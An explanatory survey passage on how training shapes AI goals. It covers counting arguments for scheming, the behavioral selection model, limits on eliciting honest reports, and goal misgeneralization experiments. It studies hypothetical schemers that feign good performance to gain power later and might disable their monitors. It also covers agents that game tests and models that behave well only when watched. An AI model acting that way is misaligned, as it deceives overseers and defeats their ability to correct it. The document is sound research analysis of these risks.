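Every row has the same data and the same set of fitting rules, but the best guess about a red coin on the right changes from "no" to "yes" and back, depending on the prior. Guesses about goals depend on the prior in the same way, but nobody knows the weights for goals.

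### The counting argument for scheming

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. The best-known example concerns *schemers*, which Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines as AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power for themselves or other AIs later.

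Suppose developers reward an AI for the gold coins it collects in each training run, or *episode*. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as collecting gold coins, collecting something that almost always comes with gold coins, or getting the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips or staples, as long as it expects good performance now to bring it power later. Many more goals would therefore make an AI scheme, so all else equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

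Carlsmith calls this the *strict* counting argument and doesn't fully accept it. The argument treats training as a uniform draw from individual models, but training may favour one kind of model over another. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but we don't know which food Bob prefers, it isn't clear that a Chinese restaurant is ten times as likely. The table shows the same difference, with weight spread evenly over rules in the first row and over kinds of rule in the third.

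Gradient descent could also quickly cancel a large majority of schemer goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, and each step can halve that ratio. A hundred steps, a small part of a large training run, would then cancel the majority. But this works only if training selects against schemers. It might do so because schemers need extra reasoning to work out why good performance serves their long-term goals and to watch for chances to act on them. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals.

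He relies instead on what he calls the *hazy* counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason why training would avoid it. He admits the argument is informal. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in somewhat better-than-human AIs that pursue goals, understand their situation and are trained with standard methods.

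### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function can fit the 992 examples and give any of these sums for each other pair, so only an extremely small share of the fitting functions get even half of the other pairs right. A function drawn uniformly from those that fit would almost certainly fail on new pairs, yet trained networks generalise.

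Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so limited capacity doesn't explain why training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on held-out data. These networks lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments fail because they rely on the *principle of indifference*, which gives every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, if a falling die were equally likely to come to rest at any angle, it would often end up balanced on a corner. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

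In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argued that we should count networks instead of functions, because many more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. Counted this way, most networks that fit the addition examples could well be good at addition. This agrees with experiments by Mingard and colleagues on networks with random weights.

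The comparison with overfitting does not refute the corrected count, but the count depends on weights for goals, which nobody has measured. One participant also asked what counting adds once there are weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true probability of heads is close to 60%.

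A network that overfits by memorising its training data fails on held-out examples, so developers notice the problem and can correct it. A competent schemer would pass the same check, because giving the right answers is part of its plan. Ordinary networks' success on held-out data is therefore good evidence against a uniform draw over functions, but it can't show that a particular network isn't scheming.

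The overfitting example defeats the strict counting argument, since nobody can defend equal weights for all functions. But it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%, which would need positive evidence that training favours other goals. Belrose and Pope offer some. They argue, though only briefly, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, for instance, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can escape.

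### Which motivations survive training

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*, which is based on cause and effect rather than counting. A *cognitive pattern* is anything in an AI's processing that drives its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high-scoring actions, and those patterns go on to influence the AI in deployment. The model predicts that an AI will have the motivations that are best at causing their own selection in this way.

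Three kinds of pattern do this about equally well:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or want to influence deployment, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want influence because it helps them achieve some long-term goal.
- *Kludges* are collections of habits that happened to score well, such as flattering users.

Suppose training rewards an AI for code that passes certain tests, and the AI learns to write code that handles only those tests. A reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all cheat like this in training. In deployment, a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get a high score, and a schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it. A kludge would probably repeat the shortcuts it learned rather than carry out a strategy unlike anything in training.

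The model explains why these three are candidates, but selection by behaviour can't separate patterns that produce identical behaviour, so the choice depends on a prior, as with the seven rules. The model also stops at the end of training. One of its two originators later stressed that it leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations, and that reflection may turn out to be the main influence on them. AIs with long memories that communicate with each other might also develop new motivations in deployment, much as culture shapes human ones. In that case, the goal that eventually drives an AI might not have been in the training-compatible set.

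### A theorem without a prior

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result that needs no weights. They study how to train an AI to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and developers reward an AI for matching the labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two rules give different answers when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

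Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. Write *S* for the set of conditions that the developers can use in training, σ for one of these conditions, and *E* for the expected score of a policy π. Training is ambiguous between two objectives *U* and *Ũ* if, for every σ in *S*,

$$\arg\max_{\pi} E_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi} E_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U],$$

which means that the same policies are best for both. The proof takes an agent that pursues *Ũ* perfectly under all conditions. Its policies are also perfect for *U* in training, so a training strategy that might return any agent with a perfect training record might return this one. Under some other condition, where the two objectives diverge, it then does very badly by *U*.

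Perfect feedback therefore can't guarantee honesty if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside training. Flawed feedback is worse, because if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every agent that scores as highly as possible there must give the evaluator's answers instead of its own beliefs.

The theorem about perfect feedback applies to training strategies that are *indifferent* between agents with perfect records, meaning that, as far as the developers know, the strategy could produce either agent. So the theorem shows that training could produce a dishonest agent, but not how likely that is. It would not apply to a training method if there were evidence that the method favours honest agents. Friedl and colleagues suggest looking for ways to use an AI's internal workings as feedback, which could distinguish two agents that give the same answers.

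### Does a network have one goal?

Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a goal, and in the counting argument for scheming each model has one. Belrose and Pope object that a network may have no single goal. They reject what they call *goal realism*, the view that a goal is a separate part of an AI that explains the rest of its behaviour. Their own view, *goal reductionism*, is that an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour.

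They argue that a system's explicit internal objective may not be its goal. Suppose a hospital program uses a language model to generate many surgery plans and chooses the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the program would probably choose ones that exploit flaws in the second network, such as cleaning the operating room over and over without ever operating. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

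Carlsmith takes seriously a similar possibility, that a model's goals and skills form a tangle of heuristics. He thinks this makes scheming somewhat less likely, because training on short episodes shapes the whole tangle around short-term results. Redirecting it towards long-term power would take bigger changes than editing one separate goal.

Even if a network has no goal, training may not determine how it behaves in new situations. In the new building, the robot first chooses between switching off and going through the door. If we give equal weight to each action, it switches off half the time, but if we give equal weight to each of the ten rearranged goals, it does so only a tenth of the time. The difference of 40 percentage points comes from assuming that the robot looks ahead to nine rooms and values each one separately. A robot that runs on habits might go through the door because doors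 usually led somewhere useful in training.

Belrose and Pope illustrate the problem with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that evolution can't determine whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, since almost every black dot in its surroundings is a fly. They reply that there is no precise fact about what the frog aims at, and that evolution and training need only produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. This works as long as developers can foresee those situations. Belrose and Pope say it is an open question which of an AI's learned patterns will determine its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

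## Which goals agents acquire, and attempts to list them, from 2021

Nobody has measured how much weight training gives each goal in a large AI system. But in a small video game, experimenters can train an agent where two goals require the same actions, then change the game so the goals require different actions and see which one its behaviour follows.

### A coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first version 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so memorising a route doesn't help. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

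When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the enemies, so it had kept its skills. Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in just 2% of levels missed it far less often, and raising that share reduced the misses further.

An agent that runs to the end of the level might be trying to go right or trying to reach the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The agent was trained using an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the actor's behaviour fitted "go right" and the critic's estimates fitted "go to the wall", although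 the reward was for the coin.

Some agents acquired goals that didn't match the reward exactly. In a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. When the training mazes scattered the cheese over a small region in that corner, the agents still relied on location, although this lost them some reward. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A list of only the goals that fit the reward exactly would leave such goals out, so a useful list needs a tolerance, as a Rashomon set does.

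### Colour, shape and the random seed

In a further maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, that the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, and that this erased the line in about half the levels but the gem in only a fifth. The agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because the gem was the only object it could see.

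They rebuilt the maze with a fixed size, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to about 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents. A trained agent reached an object in four steps on average, compared with 96 for random moves. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

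First, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. Many of the same agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. Most remained competent in both tests. Whether an agent seemed to care about colour or shape therefore depended on its seed and on the colour the experimenters picked for the test.

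They propose an explanation based on how a computer stores pictures. Each picture consists of three grids of numbers, or *channels*, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel alone. If it uses green, a green line looks just like a yellow one, and a red line may be invisible. On plain black backgrounds, a new set of 100 agents split roughly evenly between red lines and green ones. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how the agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line. Much of the apparent choice between colour and shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of channel, which few people would have thought to list as a possible goal.

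The channels don't fully explain which goals agents acquire. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, which appears in only one channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to choose the same object, but about half chose a yellow line and the rest a red gem.

To look for rare cases, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They searched 22 measurements per agent for oddities, so it isn't surprising that some agent was unique in some way. But each agent played 1,000 levels with each pair, so such a strong preference is unlikely to be a measurement error.

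### The cost of a list made by retraining

Could developers list the goals that a training procedure produces by running it many times? Suppose a goal appears in a share *p* of runs. The chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so for a 95% chance they need

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a goal that appears in one run in 500, that is 1,497 runs. The table gives the time on a single GPU for the simplified and original mazes.

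| Share of runs with the goal | Runs needed | At 40 minutes each | At 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 19 hours | 48 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 8 days | 1.4 years |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 6 weeks | 6.8 years |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 | 4.6 years | 273 years |

The last row is included because nobody knows how rare Agent-439's preference is. One case in 512 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 for the true rate. A batch of 512 runs would miss a 1-in-500 goal 36% of the time. If there were ten different goals of that rarity, it would take about 2,600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing all of them.

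Even if training produces an agent with a rare goal, researchers still have to notice it. Agent-439 reached the white line in training like the others, and its preference showed up only with a particular pair of objects. The lines and gems came in eight colours, which makes 120 possible pairs, and the 512 agents faced 11 of them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for the largest AI models.

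### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a formula that predicts an agent's goals, which could replace many of these runs. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others switched to a second goal halfway. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair.

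Nothing in training required the agents to have orderly preferences among unfamiliar objects. Yet one score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices between pairs, predicted which object it preferred in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds. Agents learned less from the second stage if the two goals shared a feature. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond mostly strengthened the preference for red.

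Brown and Young's model reproduces both effects. In a simplified version, every colour and shape has a weight that starts at 0, and an object's value is the sum of the weights of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises its two weights equally until its value reaches 1.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
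| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red, so training adds only 0.25 to each of its weights. The red diamond ends up worth 1.25, more than the red cross that the agent has just learned to reach.

In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. With 57 parameters fitted across all 298 agents, it predicted the favourite in 88% of the pairs with a clear preference, or 79% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version based only on the latest goal scored 77% and 72%. A version that left out the order of the two goals did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter much less than which goals the agent has had.

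The experiment used one seed for each training history, so it can't show how much of the remaining error comes from the seed. A model of this kind predicts the typical agent and would miss an outlier like Agent-439. Shape also mattered more than colour in these mazes, unlike in the earlier test with the yellow gem, so a preference found in one game may not hold in another.

### Searching for levels that separate two goals

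Developers can also try to prevent the wrong goal instead of predicting it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many varied levels that takes. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is perfect for the wrong goal does badly by the right one. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze, scores run from 0 to 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training has a tolerance of 0.01, meaning it accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best, it may return this one. Their first theorem shows that, in general, the wrong goal can survive whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance, but it doesn't give the probability that this happens.

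Their alternative relies on *regret*, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible score in a level θ:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy with the smallest regret in its worst level. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret close to 1 in some level where the cheese is elsewhere, even if such levels are rare. A policy within 0.01 of the best by this measure has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, which rules out the policy of going to the corner.

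In practice, a second program looks for levels where the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them. A more advanced version also makes small changes to these levels to create similar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both in three grid games, with distinguishing levels making up 0.001% to 10% of the levels. To succeed, ordinary training on a fixed mix needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two of the games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not always enough. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The best method succeeded in every game at every share above zero that they tried, but it used the exact best possible score for each level.

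If the program isn't told the best possible score, it has to guess it from the best result so far. In a game with keys and chests, agents rarely did well in the distinguishing levels by luck, so the guess was probably too low and the regret looked small. This probably explains why the more advanced method did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that developers can train in the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. The reward would be wrong if, for example, an engineer rating code overlooked subtle flaws.

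### Two candidate rewards and one human choice

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* with the coin always at the end of the level. Their program then recorded the first 50 moments of 50 new levels with the coin in random places, without assuming any information about reward there. It compared these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One matched "reach the right-hand end" and the other "get the coin".

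A person could then look at one typical picture for each candidate reward and choose between them. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. In another version, nobody chose, and the agent maximised the average of the two rewards. The test used 50,000 levels with random coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.5% |
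| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Maximises the candidate that a person chose | 71.7% |

The result shows that a program can hold more than one candidate goal and act sensibly on both. It is hard to judge how far the method extends, because the algorithm belongs to a company, Aligned AI, and the paper describes it only as using unlabelled data and *diversification*, a family of methods that train several models to fit the same data in different ways. Two candidates were enough for a game with two obvious goals, but might not be for the yellow line, which agents could find by its shape, by either of two channels or by some mixture.

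### Taxis that drive identically

Even policies that behave identically at first can behave differently later. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The experimenters calculated a perfect policy and trained 100 networks to copy it, each from a different random seed. They then checked the networks with a *model checker*, a program that calculates every situation a policy can reach and the exact probability of reaching it. They found that 82 of the networks took the same actions in the same situations.

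Yet these networks differed in how strongly they depended on their ten inputs. Some depended more on the fuel level than on the taxi's left-to-right position, while others did the opposite. The experimenters gave five of the 82 networks more jobs. With seven jobs, their chances of finishing were 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%, and none could finish nine. Nobody could have predicted this by watching them complete five jobs, however often.

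A majority vote of the five completed seven of the ten jobs. The experimenters also considered a looser rule that permits any action at least one of the five would choose. All ten jobs can be completed under this rule, but the taxi would still need a way to choose among the permitted actions each time.

These failures look like lost skill rather than new goals, since the results show only whether a taxi finished its jobs. A goal inferred from the five-job record would have been the same for all 82 networks, so it would not have predicted which would fail.

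### Could a program list goals as it lists trees?

Programs can list every good decision tree because the set of possible trees is finite, testing a tree takes little compute, a partial tree gives a bound on how well any of its completions can score, and every leaf adds a penalty. Goals can meet all four conditions in a small enough world.

Langosco and colleagues defined a finite set of goals for an agent in a small grid world, one for each square it could reach. They calculated how probable a recorded run would be if the agent were pursuing one of these goals, and if it had none. A run that went competently to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a run that got stuck. The same calculation gives a probability for each goal, which depends on the goals' starting weights.

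The three-square corridor, where the robot always steps right, allows an exact list of goals if each square is worth either 0 or 1. Of the eight possible goals, four meet the corridor's two conditions, *r*₃ ≥ *r*₂ and *r*₂ + *r*₃ ≥ 2*r*₁: (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Testing each goal takes two comparisons. A program can also prune goals without testing each one. For example, if the left-hand square is worth 1 and the right-hand one 0, the second condition fails whatever the middle square is worth, so the program can discard both goals at once.

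A penalty for each rewarded square keeps the list of goals manageable in larger worlds. An 8 × 8 grid has 2⁶⁴ goals of this kind, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but only 2,081 of them reward at most two squares. The drawback is that zero reward, which always fits, has the lowest penalty.

A list of candidate goals can be complete only for the goals its language can express. A list of squares leaves out the intended goal of CoinRun, "go to wherever the coin is", because that goal doesn't name a particular square. A list of colours and shapes would leave out "go to whatever is bright in the green channel".

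For a language model, the conditions mostly fail. Restricting goals to English sentences of up to 20 words would make the number of possible goals finite, but none of those sentences might describe what the network does. Testing whether a goal fits the training record is even harder. For "be helpful", a program would have to know the most helpful reply to every prompt. The taxi's world has 72,064 states, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Goals such as gaining influence later would also fit almost any good record, as with Carlsmith's schemers, so the test would rule out very few goals.

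Bounds for pruning the search don't carry over either. "Refuse every request" fits the record of a helpful assistant very badly, but "refuse every request unless a developer is watching" may fit it perfectly. A program that discarded the short goal and everything built from it would lose the longer one. A penalty for each word would remove many goals with such exceptions, but a short English sentence doesn't always describe something simple for a network. Many of the maze agents seem to have learned a rule that takes longer to explain than "reach the yellow line", which is a reason to be wary of a word penalty.

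Situations that distinguish between goals are useful even without a list of the goals an agent might acquire. One CoinRun level with the coin in the middle separates "get the coin" from "go right", and also separates any other goals that call for different actions there. Twenty situations with two possible responses each can sort goals into as many as a million groups. Developers can therefore start with the pairs of goals whose difference would do the most harm, and build a situation for each pair.

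This covers only goals that someone has thought of. An agent that behaves well only when developers are watching would also pass any test it recognises. A search for high regret could find some of the remaining situations without anyone naming the two goals first. For language models, though, the reward in unusual situations usually comes from human judgements or a reward model trained on them, and both are least reliable in cases that nobody foresaw.
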